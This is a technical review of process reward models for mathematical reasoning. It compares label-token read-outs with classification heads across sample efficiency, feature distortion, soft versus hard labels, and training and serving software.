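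A second experiment in *SALSA* isolates the effect of the labels' meaning. With "Y" for "follows" and "N" for "does not follow", accuracy was 85.5% before training and 95.4% after. With the two letters swapped, it was 44.7% before and 94.0% after. Training on 2,400 examples reduced the gap from 41 points to 1.4. If the new classification head was still well behind after training, a poor starting direction is unlikely to be the reason.

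The head does better in a comparison by Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*. They sorted patents into five classes, either with a head or by having the model generate a letter and a class name. With the larger of two LoRA adapters, the head beat generation on three of five backbones, by 0.5 to 7.7 points of F1, and lost on the other two, by 2.7 and 19.6 points. Their main significance test compares a Llama model with a head to a Mistral model that generates labels, and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.24). The label-generating models also had adapters with four to eight times the rank, and changing only the output format changed one model's score by 10 points.

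With 120,000 news articles, Yousefiramandi and Cooney found that neither read-out was consistently better. Every model that trained properly scored between 91% and 93%. The hypothesis predicts this result when labels are plentiful, but an easy task would also produce it.

The failed runs may matter more to a developer with few labels. Four of the eight runs with a head on Llama-3.2-3B, the best head model tested, never converged, and the averages exclude them. All eight runs of the label-generating Mistral models in the significance tests converged. The backbones differ, so the head isn't necessarily the cause, but a method that needs several attempts is less attractive than its average suggests.

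Label tokens can also fail. In *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening*, Taherinezhad, Momeni Nezhad and colleagues (2025) had only 116 training transcripts, from people with and without cognitive impairment. Training on the labels "AD" and "Healthy" generally worked best, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached an F1 of 0.83. With the same method, MedAlpaca 7B scored 0.06, detecting almost none of the impaired speakers, but it scored 0.82 with a classification head. The team scored generated answers, so a bias towards one word could have caused the low score, and a threshold on the two label probabilities might have fixed it.

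Larger models have less to learn from labels. In *Large Decision Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) read decisions from the logits of option letters, after a prompt that explains what each letter means. Without any training, a 0.8-billion-parameter model averaged 50.9% on four sets of tasks, and about 44,000 examples raised it to 66.7%. A 9-billion-parameter model rose from 76.0% to 81.2% with 2,700 examples, and to 81.9% with the full set. A 27-billion-parameter model began at 84.3% and gained only 2.3 points. A randomly initialised classification head would start near chance on these tasks, but this series didn't include one, so we can't tell how many examples it would need to match the option-letter read-out.

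### Starting from an outcome model

Uesato and colleagues trained their PRM on few step labels, but they started from their trained ORM rather than an ordinary language model. Their dataset has 9,856 step labels across 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. Because it was so small, they also cut the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷.

The ORM had already learned to predict the same two label tokens from machine-checked final answers, so the backbone and the label tokens had been trained together before the human labels were used. Uesato and colleagues sampled 96 solutions per problem for this earlier training, or about 680,000 in total if they used all 7,118 training problems.

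The ORM also behaved much like a PRM. Its predictions agreed better with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. When it chose among solutions, 14.8% of the final answers were wrong, compared with 14.1% for the PRM. Among solutions with correct answers, 4.4% had a reasoning error for the ORM and 3.5% for the PRM, a gap smaller than the disagreement between annotators. Training on human step labels seems to have refined an ability the model mostly had already.

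A classification head could have the same advantage if a developer first trained it as an ORM on machine-checked answers, then kept both the head and the backbone for training on step labels. The head would start from random weights, but it would learn its direction before the second stage, from labels that machines can produce. The low learning rate suits the second stage because the model needs only small corrections. A new head would probably need a higher rate, at least for its own weights.

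If no ORM is available, the developer can copy the vectors of two label words into the head, as *Sparsity May Be All You Need* does for instruction-tuned models. With either method, the argument that a head wastes labels on finding its direction doesn't apply.

### PRMs that reason before the verdict

*Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that ThinkPRM beat a PRM with a classification head using about 1% of the step labels. ThinkPRM writes out a check of each solution, with a verdict on every step. It trained on 1,000 such checks, which cover about 8,000 step labels from PRM800K. The classification-head PRM had the same backbone and trained on the whole dataset, which has 712,000 labels on 98,000 solutions by the paper's count. ThinkPRM scored up to 8 points higher in F1 on ProcessBench.

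This does not show that predicting label tokens requires fewer labelled steps than training a head, because ThinkPRM, like GenPRM, uses far more computation before each verdict. It typically generates 1,000 to 5,000 tokens about a solution, whereas the head scores every step in one forward pass. Both start from a model trained to reason at length, but only ThinkPRM generates such reasoning when scoring.

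The label count also excludes most of ThinkPRM's training data. A larger model, QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote the 1,000 checks, and Khalifa and colleagues used the 8,000 human labels only to filter them, keeping checks whose verdicts all matched the labels. If the checks were about as long as ThinkPRM's own, the training text ran to at least a million tokens of another model's reasoning.

Some of the improvement came from fewer output failures rather than better judgement of the mathematics. Before training, the backbones often looped, reached the length limit or gave no verdict that a program could read. Fine-tuning greatly reduced these failures in most of the models, and the smallest one gained more than 70 points of F1. A PRM that reads two logits at a marker can't fail in these ways, so it can't improve by fixing them.

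### The missing learning curve

Studies have compared the two read-outs across a wide range of label counts, but only for text classification. Each of the step-scoring studies leaves out part of the comparison.

| Source | Labels | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 32 to 96 texts | Both read-outs, different inputs |
| Taherinezhad and colleagues | 116 transcripts | Both read-outs |
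| Berdichevsky and colleagues | 2,400 sentence pairs | Both read-outs, untuned |
| Le Scao and Rush | 10 to 392,702 texts | Both read-outs, different inputs |
| Uesato and colleagues | 9,856 steps | Label tokens only |
| Khalifa and colleagues | 8,000 or 712,000 steps | Written reasoning against a head |

Suppose that label tokens saved 3,500 step labels, like the largest saving in text classification. That would be more than a third of the labels that Uesato and colleagues had, but only 0.4% of PRM800K's 800,000, too little to notice. It would be an even smaller share of Math-Shepherd's labels, which would number some 2.8 million if its 440,000 or so labelled solutions were as long as those of Uesato and colleagues. The choice of read-out is therefore most likely to matter for small, hand-labelled datasets in new subjects.

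However, the conversion from texts to steps is rough. Steps from one solution share a problem, a style and often a mistake, so 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions carry less information than 9,856 independent examples.

Khalifa and colleagues have already done half of the missing comparison. They trained their baseline PRM, which has a classification head, on 1,000, 10,000, 50,000 and 98,000 solutions. The other half would involve training a PRM with the same backbone on the same solutions to predict "Yes" or "No" at each marker without generating any text first. A few smaller sets, down to perhaps 100 solutions, would cover the range where the hypothesis predicts the largest gap.

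A fair comparison would give both PRMs the same question about the step, the same marker and the same two-token loss, and would tune each learning rate separately. It would choose the training subsets by problem, so that a larger set adds new problems and not just more attempts at old ones. The validation set should be small when the training set is small, because tuning on thousands of extra labels would hide the effect of having few training labels. Training several times at each size and counting the failed runs would show whether a new head is less accurate or only fails to train more often.

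Two more versions would help explain any gap. One is a head whose weights start as the vectors for "Yes" and "No". If it matches the label tokens, the starting weights explain their lead. The other swaps the two words, as in *SALSA*, to measure how many step labels it takes to undo a bad start. Measuring the whole curve again, starting from a trained ORM, would test whether training on cheap outcome labels removes the difference.

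## Which read-out makes better use of what the backbone already knows?

Besides saving labels, label tokens may make better use of the backbone's pretrained knowledge than a new head does. This argument combines three claims that need different evidence:

- A label token's probability is informative before any PRM training.
- Training through label tokens disturbs the backbone less than training through a new head, so the PRM copes better with unfamiliar problems.
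- The model can still write text after PRM training.

### Scores from an untrained model

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had language models judge their own answers without training them for it. The prompt shows the question and the model's answer, offers the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and stops before the choice. The score, called P(True), is the probability the model assigns to option A. The tasks included trivia, arithmetic, GSM8K solutions and computer code, and the models had between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. Larger models were better judges in almost all cases. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall.

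Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was typically close to 50%. Adding examples mainly improved calibration (when scores are calibrated, about 70% of the answers scored 0.7 are correct). The area under the curve, which depends only on how the scores rank the answers, improved less. The untrained models could therefore already rank answers to some extent, but their scores were on the wrong scale. The scale matters little in a best-of-N test but a great deal with a fixed threshold of 0.5.

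Training a model for chat with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also distorts the scale. Kadavath and colleagues found that an RLHF model was very poorly calibrated, but dividing its logits by 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. Developers who build a PRM from a chat model may need a similar correction if they use the model's scores before PRM training.

Gadetsky and colleagues provide the evidence for individual steps. Their baseline reads the probabilities of "+" and "-" from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which had no training on step labels. It considers every possible position of the first error and multiplies the probabilities of the matching verdicts. Suppose that the two-token scores for the ticket solution are 0.95, 0.30 and 0.40:

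| Hypothesis | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| First error at step 1 | 0.05 | 0.050 |
| First error at step 2 | 0.95 × 0.70 | 0.665 |
| First error at step 3 | 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.60 | 0.171 |
| No error | 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.40 | 0.114 |

The baseline picks step 2, and it needs no threshold. These are its F1 scores on ProcessBench, next to those of the PRM that the team trained from the same backbone:

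| Read-out | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained "+" and "-" | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| Trained two-layer head | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 |

The untrained label tokens average 37.2, compared with 31.5 for Math-Shepherd's trained label-token PRM. The comparison favors the untrained tokens because their backbone is newer and twice as large. Still, a model can clearly locate many errors without training on step labels.

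The second row shows that a head can also acquire this knowledge. The head was trained only on the backbone's own "+" and "-" probabilities, yet it scored 8 to 13 points higher than they did. The gain may not come from the head, because the training signal came from judging several solutions together, whereas the baseline judges each one alone, and only the trained PRM had an adapter. Training a PRM on the same signal but keeping "+" and "-" as its read-out would separate these effects.

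### The same idea in robotics

*TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) uses an untrained label token to reward robots for progress on a task. The prompt contains a video, a statement that the robot in it completes a given task, and a request to decide whether the statement is true. The reward is the log probability of "True" over the full vocabulary. It should rise as the video gets longer.

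The table shows how well the order of the scores matched the order of the frames in 497 successful attempts. A value of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

| Method | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained probability of "True" | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.942 |
| Untrained probability of "True" | Molmo2-8B | 0.619 |
| Untrained, writes progress as a number | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.316 |
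| Untrained, writes progress as a number | Molmo2-8B | −0.003 |
| Trained reward model | Robometer-4B | 0.858 |

With the same backbone, reading a token's probability worked far better than having the model write a number. The number-writing method also shuffles the frames, so the output format may not explain the whole gap. Robometer has a smaller backbone, so its lower score isn't evidence against trained reward models in general.

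Any score that rose with time would do well on this test, so Chen, Harrison and colleagues also paired 150 successful videos with instructions for other tasks. The average reward fell from −1.68 to −5.04, or from about 0.19 to 0.006 when converted back to probabilities. The reward clearly depends on the instruction, but a threshold of 0.5 would reject a typical success.

The method is also sensitive to the prompt. Adding a chat template could reduce performance substantially. Gemini 2.5 Pro requires one, which may partly explain why it reached only 0.430 on a second collection of robot videos, against 0.874 for Qwen3-VL-8B. The method also relied on some supervision, because the team needed labelled attempts to choose "True" as the token whose probability differed most between successes and failures.

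### What a new head can learn

Before training, label tokens can give a useful score and a randomly initialised head can't. Kadavath and colleagues considered both a new head and a verbal method when they wanted a model to predict whether it could answer a question before it tried. In the verbal method, the model states its confidence as a percentage. They had hoped this would carry over better to new tasks with a few examples in the prompt, but early experiments showed no major gains, and they chose the head. They give no figures for those experiments, and writing a percentage is not the same as comparing two label tokens.

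They then trained the head and the whole 52-billion-parameter model together, either on trivia alone or on four tasks. The table shows the area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

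A head trained only on trivia was useful for arithmetic but not much better than chance on story completion. Its scores on unfamiliar tasks were often badly calibrated, and mostly too low. Without a label-token model trained on the same trivia questions for comparison, we can't tell whether the head caused these problems.

### How a random head can distort the backbone

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains how a new head could make a model worse on unfamiliar data. While the head is still learning, training also changes the backbone to suit the head's current weights. This changes the hidden states of inputs like the training data more than those of other inputs. The final head fits the changed hidden states, so it does badly on inputs whose hidden states changed less.

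A small linear model shows the effect. The backbone turns two input numbers into one feature, 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, and the head multiplies it by v. Suppose v = 2 is right for every input, but x₂ is 0 in all the training data. The trained model then has to score the input (0, 1), for which the right answer is 1.6.

| Training | Final v | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Answer for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
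| Head only | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| Everything, from v = 0 | 1.02 | 1.18 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Everything, from v = 1 | 1.25 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Head first, then everything | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.60 |

All four models fit the training data perfectly, because v times the weight on x₁ is always 1.2. When the head and the backbone train together, both change to bring that product to 1.2. The weight on x₂ gets no gradient and stays at 0.8, so it no longer matches the smaller v. Stopping early doesn't help, because v never gets close to 2 during training.

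Kumar and colleagues prove a more general version for linear models with squared error. The guaranteed minimum error on unfamiliar data grows with what they call the head's alignment error. Write v₀ for the starting head and v* for the ideal one:

alignment error = |(v₀ · v*)² − (v* · v*)²|

In the example, this is 16 for a start at 0, 12 for a start at 1, and 0 for a start at 2. The start at 1 has the right sign, but it is too small and still distorts the backbone. Label tokens may have the same problem. The difference between the vectors for "Yes" and "No" may point in a useful direction, but if the untrained scores are near 0.5, as P(True) scores were without examples, the backbone may still have to change a lot.

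The remedy is to train the head on a frozen backbone first and then train both together. The first stage adds little computation because the backbone's hidden states don't change, so the developer can compute them once. Kumar and colleagues tested this method on image classifiers, using ten test sets that differed from the training images. For example, a model trained on sketches was tested on photographs.

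| Training | Accuracy on familiar images (%) | Accuracy on unfamiliar images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Head only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Head first, then everything | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Training the head first was best on average in both columns. On a dataset of animal photographs, it also reduced how far the features moved on average, from 0.0188 to 0.0011 for familiar images and from 0.0167 to 0.0009 for unfamiliar ones. The benefit depends on good pretrained features and a large difference between training and test data. On two test sets that closely copied the training data, ordinary fine-tuning beat training the head alone.

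None of this requires label tokens. If a PRM with a randomly initialized head does badly on unfamiliar problems, the developer can keep the head and train it first.

### Whether label tokens change the backbone less

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, offer a theory of why training through label words might need only small changes. When a model trains on an example x′, its output for another example x changes by approximately:

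change in output for x ≈ −(learning rate) × (slope of the loss for x′) × K(x, x′)

The kernel, K, measures the similarity between two inputs, x and x′. It is the dot product of two gradients, which describe how each weight affects the output for each input. K generally changes as the model trains. If it stays almost fixed, the model is in effect reweighting features it already had instead of learning new ones. Malladi and colleagues call this kernel behaviour.

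The theory requires a task that the pretrained model can already nearly solve. With a suitable prompt, a sufficiently large model would predict the right label word before any training, so the slope of the loss, r − y, would be close to zero. A randomly initialized head can't meet this condition, however good the backbone is, because its initial scores are unrelated to the labels.

Across 14 language tasks, Malladi and colleagues found that fine-tuning with a prompt often showed kernel behaviour, and that the kernel needed a meaningful prompt to perform well. It didn't perform well for models with a classification head. The team had already trained each head on the frozen backbone, so a poor starting head is an unlikely explanation. However, the models with heads also had no prompt and read a different position, as in the few-label experiments by Gao and colleagues, so the prompt may be what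 keeps the changes small. The tasks were small, and the models filled in masked words instead of predicting the next token.

Label tokens may not be enough on their own. Lightman and colleagues' PRM predicts a label token, yet they describe the move from ordinary language modelling to this task as "a large distribution shift" and link it to the need for low learning rates. This is compatible with Malladi and colleagues' theory. A verdict is not a natural continuation of a solution step, so the task probably fails the theory's condition even though the read-out uses the vocabulary.

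Their PRM still worked on new material despite the shift. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it chose a correct answer from 100 attempts per question 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for their ORM and 61.3% for a majority vote. The ORM used a read-out like that of Cobbe and colleagues, but it also trained on different solutions and on outcome labels, so its lower score is weak evidence about read-outs.

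### Keeping a language-modelling loss

Another way to limit the disturbance is to keep training the model on text. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the unembedding matrix next to a new reward head, so that both read the same hidden states, and minimise a weighted sum:

total loss = (1 − α) × reward loss + α × text loss

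The simplest text loss raises the probability of the better response in each training pair. The team trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on pairs of chat responses from Unified-Feedback and measured how often it preferred the better response. One of the three test sets also came from Unified-Feedback, and the other two came from sources not used in training.

| Training pairs | What trains | Unified-Feedback (%) | HHH-Alignment (%) | MT-Bench (%) |
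|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | Head only | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Everything | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Everything, with text loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Head only | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Everything | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Everything, with text loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

The text loss helped in every column, and it helped more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. The gains were also larger with fewer training pairs. All the models use a reward head, so a developer can get this benefit without switching to label tokens.

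Yang, Ding and colleagues attribute the gains partly to less distortion of the pretrained features. The gains may instead come from extra training on the same preferences, since the text loss raises the probability of the preferred response. Applying the text loss to unrelated text would test whether preserving the features is enough. Other methods can also improve results on unfamiliar data. With 400,000 pairs, an ensemble of three ordinary reward models scored 73.7% on MT-Bench, slightly more than the model with the text loss.

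Training only the head gave better results on unfamiliar data than training everything at once in the image experiments, but on the reward task it gave the worst results in every column, even though the head had a nonlinear layer. The frozen hidden states evidently lacked something the reward task needed, or held it in a form the head couldn't use. The PRM developer's problem is probably closer to the reward task, because a language model has no particular reason to represent a step's correctness at the step's last token.

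Cobbe and colleagues had already trained their GSM8K maths verifier with and without a language-modelling loss, and called including it "a strict improvement". They weighted the two losses equally and trained on an equal mix of original solutions and solutions labelled for correctness, repeating each original 100 times to match its 100 labelled samples. They suggest that a better understanding of how solutions are written helps the verifier tell good ones from bad. They suspect this is also why starting the verifier from the model that wrote the solutions worked slightly better than starting from the original pretrained model.

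Lightman and colleagues trained their own ORMs without the language-modelling loss. They don't report a comparison, so their choice isn't evidence that the loss had stopped helping. They had also already trained all their backbones on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, which may have provided some of the same benefit.

### Whether the model can still write

A label-token PRM keeps its unembedding matrix, so it can still generate text, but the text may be poor. The PRM loss applies only at the markers, so it doesn't train the model to predict ordinary words. Because all positions share the backbone's weights, an update that improves a label prediction also changes the hidden states the model uses to generate text.

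Suppose training moves a hidden state by (0.16, 0.02, 0.10), a tenth of the difference between the vectors for "+" and "-" in the earlier example. The logit of "+" relative to "-" rises by 0.36. But the logit of an unrelated token with the vector (1, 0, 0) also rises, by 0.16, and the logit of one with the vector (−1, 0, 0) falls by the same amount. Over thousands of updates, such side effects could change which word the model writes next.

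The full-vocabulary loss also causes a more direct problem, since it trains the model to give every token except the labels a low probability at the marker. If the marker is a line break, which also appears in the solutions the model writes, the model may produce a "+" where the next step should begin. A marker that never appears in ordinary text should make this less likely. The two-token loss doesn't train the model to lower the other tokens' probabilities, although it still changes the backbone.

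A classification head has the same weakness. A developer can keep the old unembedding matrix next to the head, but if only the verdicts train the backbone, the matrix is applied to changed hidden states. With either read-out, a language-modelling loss protects the model's writing. The results from Cobbe and colleagues and from Yang, Ding and colleagues show that such a loss improves the model's judgement, but they don't measure how much of its writing ability survives. To measure that, a developer would have to compare the accuracy of the model's solutions before and after PRM training.

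LoRA is a simpler safeguard if the developer leaves the original weights and embeddings unchanged. Turning off the adapter restores the original model exactly, whichever read-out the PRM uses. But the model then can't write and score in the same pass, because the two tasks need different hidden states.

### The limits of a frozen backbone

Freezing the backbone allows both at once and guarantees that the text stays the same. Zhang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward*, do this so that a model can score possible continuations while it writes. They add a narrow reward channel that runs through every layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, instead of a head on top. At each layer, the channel reads the backbone's current vector and updates its own without changing the backbone.

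With the backbone frozen, choosing continuations by this score beat ordinary generation in 79.7% of comparisons on three sets of chat prompts. The same reward model labelled the training data and judged the comparisons. The result therefore shows that the channel learned to imitate that model, but it doesn't directly measure what people prefer.

The channel, which has 35.7 million parameters, also predicted the reward better than heads that read only the backbone's top layer. One of these heads had a single layer with about 4,000 parameters. Another had four layers with 50.3 million and did better than the smaller one. Zhang, Hong and Yu conclude that the task needs information from all the backbone's layers. They do not specify whether the backbone was frozen or trained in this comparison, though they ran experiments with both. They predicted the quality of chat responses, not the correctness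 of reasoning steps.

*Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) reports a similar pattern for true and false statements. It trains a three-layer classifier on a frozen model's hidden states from layer 24, because other late layers worked better than the last one. The last layer's states are used to predict the next token, so they may already have lost information that this prediction doesn't need.

Label tokens have this limit too, because their scores also come from the final hidden state. If the backbone is frozen, the developer can change that state only by changing the input, for example by asking whether the step is correct. A classification head can also take its input from earlier layers, which the vocabulary vectors were not trained to work with.

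## What labels, software and later uses does each read-out allow?

Hard labels are easier to use with label tokens than soft ones, because the target at each marker is normally one token, and no token means 0.75. Math-Shepherd's method produces both hard and soft labels, but Wang and colleagues trained their PRM on the hard ones "for the sake of convenience", since these fit a standard language-modelling pipeline without changes to the model.

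Soft labels need only a small change to the loss. Suppose that six of the eight continuations from a step reach the right answer, so its soft label is 0.75. The target is then a distribution that gives 0.75 to "+" and 0.25 to "-". If r is the two-token score, the cross-entropy is:

loss = −0.75 log r − 0.25 log(1 − r)

| Score r | Loss | Slope with respect to the difference between the logits |
|---|---|---|
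| 0.50 | 0.693 | −0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.562 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.787 | 0.20 |

The slope is r − 0.75, the same as for a classification head, so the loss is lowest when the score equals the label. The logit of "+" is then 1.10 above the logit of "-". The loss for this step can't fall below 0.562, so a high training loss with soft labels doesn't by itself mean that the PRM is poor.

A developer can train on soft labels with the standard pipeline. For a step labelled 0.75, training on eight copies, six with the target "+" and two with the target "-", gives an average loss equal to the soft-label loss. Drawing the target at random each time, with a 0.75 chance of "+", has the same effect on average and needs no copies.

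OpenRLHF, an open-source library for training language models with reinforcement learning, has had a process reward model (PRM) loss that accepts soft labels. *Demystifying OpenRLHF Loss Functions*, by Baobao Algorithm Notes, reproduces the code, which finds the markers in the input, keeps the logits of exactly two label tokens, and compares them with the target distribution. With hard labels, developers can use either this two-token loss or the full-vocabulary loss.

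The reproduced code can mishandle datasets that leave some markers unlabelled. PyTorch, the library that computes the loss, skips a label of −100 only if the labels are class numbers. With soft labels, it treats the −100 as part of the target, so the slope r − y becomes r + 100. One unlabelled marker would then push its score down at least a hundred times as hard as a step labelled 0. Cutting each solution off after its first error avoids this.

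Fractional labels need a similar check when training a classification head. Hugging Face's PRM trainer accepts booleans or floats as labels, but it trains a two-class token classifier. The usual loss for such a model expects integer class labels. If the software rounded 0.75 down to 0, a good step would be labelled an error.

### What hard and soft labels measure

With either read-out, a PRM learns a different quantity from soft labels than from hard labels. Let p be the true chance that a continuation from a step succeeds. The soft label equals p on average. The hard label is 1 if at least one of eight continuations succeeds, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸.

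| Chance of success p | Average soft label | Average hard label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.66 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

If 40% of continuations from a correct step in a difficult problem succeed, the step almost always gets a hard label of 1. A well-trained PRM that uses soft labels would score the step 0.40, and a threshold of 0.5 would mark it as an error. However, hard labels can also mark a wrong step as correct if the solver sometimes corrects it later.

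Zhang and colleagues compared hard and soft labels with a classification head. They used cross-entropy for the hard labels and squared error for the soft ones, so the loss changed along with the labels. Before filtering, the results were similar. Best-of-8 accuracy was 65.5% with hard labels and 64.4% with soft ones, and ProcessBench F1 was 40.2 with both. They then took three million examples and kept the half in which a large language model and the continuations placed the error at the same position. On this filtered data, hard labels did substantially better on both tests.

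Zhang and colleagues argue that a soft label below 1 on a correct step makes right and wrong steps harder to tell apart. They add that eight continuations give only a crude estimate of the chance of success. If the true chance is 0.75, the standard error of the soft label is about 0.15.

The filter may also favour hard labels because it checks the position of the error, which hard labels record. It leaves the fractions used as soft labels as noisy as before. If two of eight continuations from a correct step succeed, the second model can confirm the hard label of 1, but the soft label is still 0.25.

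The change of loss is another possible cause. If the score comes from a sigmoid, the slope of the squared error is 2(r − y)r(1 − r). For a score r of 0.99 and a target y of 0, that is about 0.02, compared with 0.99 for cross-entropy, so squared error corrects confident mistakes much more slowly. Training on the filtered soft labels with cross-entropy would show how much the loss contributed.

The source of the labels also affects how to combine the step scores. For PRMs trained on sampled continuations, Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score worked better in best-of-N than the product or minimum of all the step scores. Their explanation is that each score estimates the chance of eventual success, so the last one takes the whole solution into account. For PRMs trained on human labels or a language model's verdicts, the product and the minimum worked better than the last score.

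### Adding a second output

A model that uses heads is easy to extend, because a developer can attach another head to the same hidden state. Chen, He and colleagues (2025) do this with BiRM, the model in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*. One linear head predicts whether the current step is correct, and a second predicts whether the partial solution will lead to the right answer.

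A large language model, DeepSeek-V3, labelled the steps as correct or incorrect. The labels for the second head can come from sampled continuations, or from copying the correctness of the final answer to every step. Both heads train with squared error, and a weighted sum of their losses updates the shared backbone. The score of a partial solution is:

score = correctness of the steps so far + β × predicted chance of success

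Suppose two partial solutions both have a correctness of 0.9, but their predicted chances of success are 0.8 and 0.3. With β = 1, they score 1.7 and 1.2, whereas a PRM that scores only correctness gives both the same score.

The table shows best-of-N accuracy averaged over three sets of maths problems and three values of N, from 128 to 512.

| Backbone | Correctness head only (%) | Both heads (%) |
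|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.9 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.3 | 68.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 51.5 | 54.1 |

Both columns use classification heads, so the gain comes from the second prediction and its labels. A label-token PRM could make the same two predictions. It would need "+" and "-" for correctness and another pair, such as "A" and "B", for future success, with a separate two-token softmax for each pair. A full-vocabulary softmax would be awkward because the probabilities of all four tokens together could not exceed 1.

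The PRM of Li and colleagues is a hybrid, with label tokens for the step score, μ, and a linear head for its reliability, κ. Together μ and κ define a beta distribution, which spreads probability over the values between 0 and 1. Its mean is μ, and its width is:

standard deviation = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

For a score of 0.75, the standard deviation is 0.19 if κ is 4 and 0.04 if κ is 99.

Instead of turning the successful continuations into a soft label, the training loss uses their number. The loss is −log of the probability that the model gives to that number. These are the probabilities for eight continuations and a score of 0.75:

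| κ | Six succeed | Two succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.170 | 0.036 |
| Very large | 0.311 | 0.004 |

A large κ lowers the loss when the score fits the result and raises it sharply when the score is wrong, so the head has to learn where the score is likely to be wrong. A second term in the loss also penalises a large κ when the score and the observed fraction disagree.

Li and colleagues compared this hybrid model with a PRM trained by cross-entropy on soft labels, using four backbones. When the models chose among 16 solutions, the hybrid's average accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher. Its selection rule also penalises solutions with many uncertain steps, so the gain may not come entirely from better scores. Using κ to decide when to stop generating solutions took up to 33.57% fewer tokens than always generating 16, and improved accuracy.

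A head suits κ because κ can be any number above a small minimum, and a pair of verdict words does not naturally express such a number. Li and colleagues did not need a new layer for the step score itself.

### Software for training

A label-token PRM that uses hard labels doesn't need a dedicated trainer. *RLHF-Reward-Modeling*, RLHFlow's code repository, follows Math-Shepherd in using hard labels and an ordinary fine-tuning pipeline. Its installation instructions use Axolotl, a general program for fine-tuning language models.

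A classification head needs software that attaches a new layer and aligns the labels with the markers. Hugging Face's experimental trainer does both, but the company may change it at any time. In the documentation's example, training a 0.5-billion-parameter model on a tenth of the Math-Shepherd data takes about an hour on eight GPUs.

OpenRLHF may no longer offer its label-token trainer. *Supervised & Preference Training (SFT / RM / DPO)*, its guide for version 0.10.2, describes trainers for supervised fine-tuning, reward models and direct preference optimisation, but none for PRMs. The package page, which has news up to September 2026, doesn't list one either. Version 0.10.2 also rejects older names for settings such as the learning rate, so commands from earlier tutorials may fail. A developer who only wants the soft-label loss could copy its few lines into another trainer.

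### Software for serving

vLLM can return step scores from both kinds of PRM. vLLM's *Reward Usages* lists Math-Shepherd's PRM as an ordinary language model and gives Qwen's PRM a class of its own. For Math-Shepherd's PRM, the user has to provide three settings:

- the pooling type "STEP", which tells the program to select scores by step
- the number that identifies the step marker in the vocabulary
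- the numbers that identify the two label tokens

The documentation's example uses 123, 456 and 789 as placeholder token IDs, and the user has to look up the real ones in the model's tokeniser. The example for Qwen's PRM needs none of these settings because the model's class already defines its head.

If the user doesn't identify a marker, vLLM returns scores for all tokens, according to its description of the settings. The user can quickly check for this by comparing the number of scores with the number of steps. For Math-Shepherd's PRM, the user can also run the egg-selling problem from the model card, which lists the expected scores.

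These tests are useful because a model can load correctly and still give different scores. In *Mixedbread reranker on vLLM /score*, a post on vLLM's forum, a user describes converting a reranker with the label tokens "0" and "1" into a classifier. Its scores differed from those of the original developer's library. The two versions ranked a small set of documents the same way but ranked ten longer ones differently. The user ran them on different hardware, and a difference in the prompt format could also have caused the mismatch.

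vLLM is not necessarily faster for this work. According to vLLM's *Pooling Models*, the project supports models that return scores or vectors mainly for convenience, and doesn't guarantee any improvement over using Hugging Face's software directly.

A label-token PRM can also run on a server that only generates text, as long as the server returns next-token probabilities. The user sends a separate request for one token after each step and reads the probabilities of the two labels. If the server returns probabilities for only the most likely tokens, one of the labels may be missing. A classification head needs a server that supports that head.

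### The cost of the full vocabulary

Calculating logits for the whole vocabulary adds little computation if the software does it only at the end of each step. A PRM with the dimensions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B has about 6.5 billion parameters, excluding its input embeddings and unembedding matrix, and each takes part in roughly one multiplication per token. For an input of 400 tokens with ten steps, the backbone therefore performs about 2.6 trillion multiplications, not counting those that compare positions in attention.

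| Output | Multiplications | Compared with the backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Linear head, ten markers | 36,000 | Negligible |
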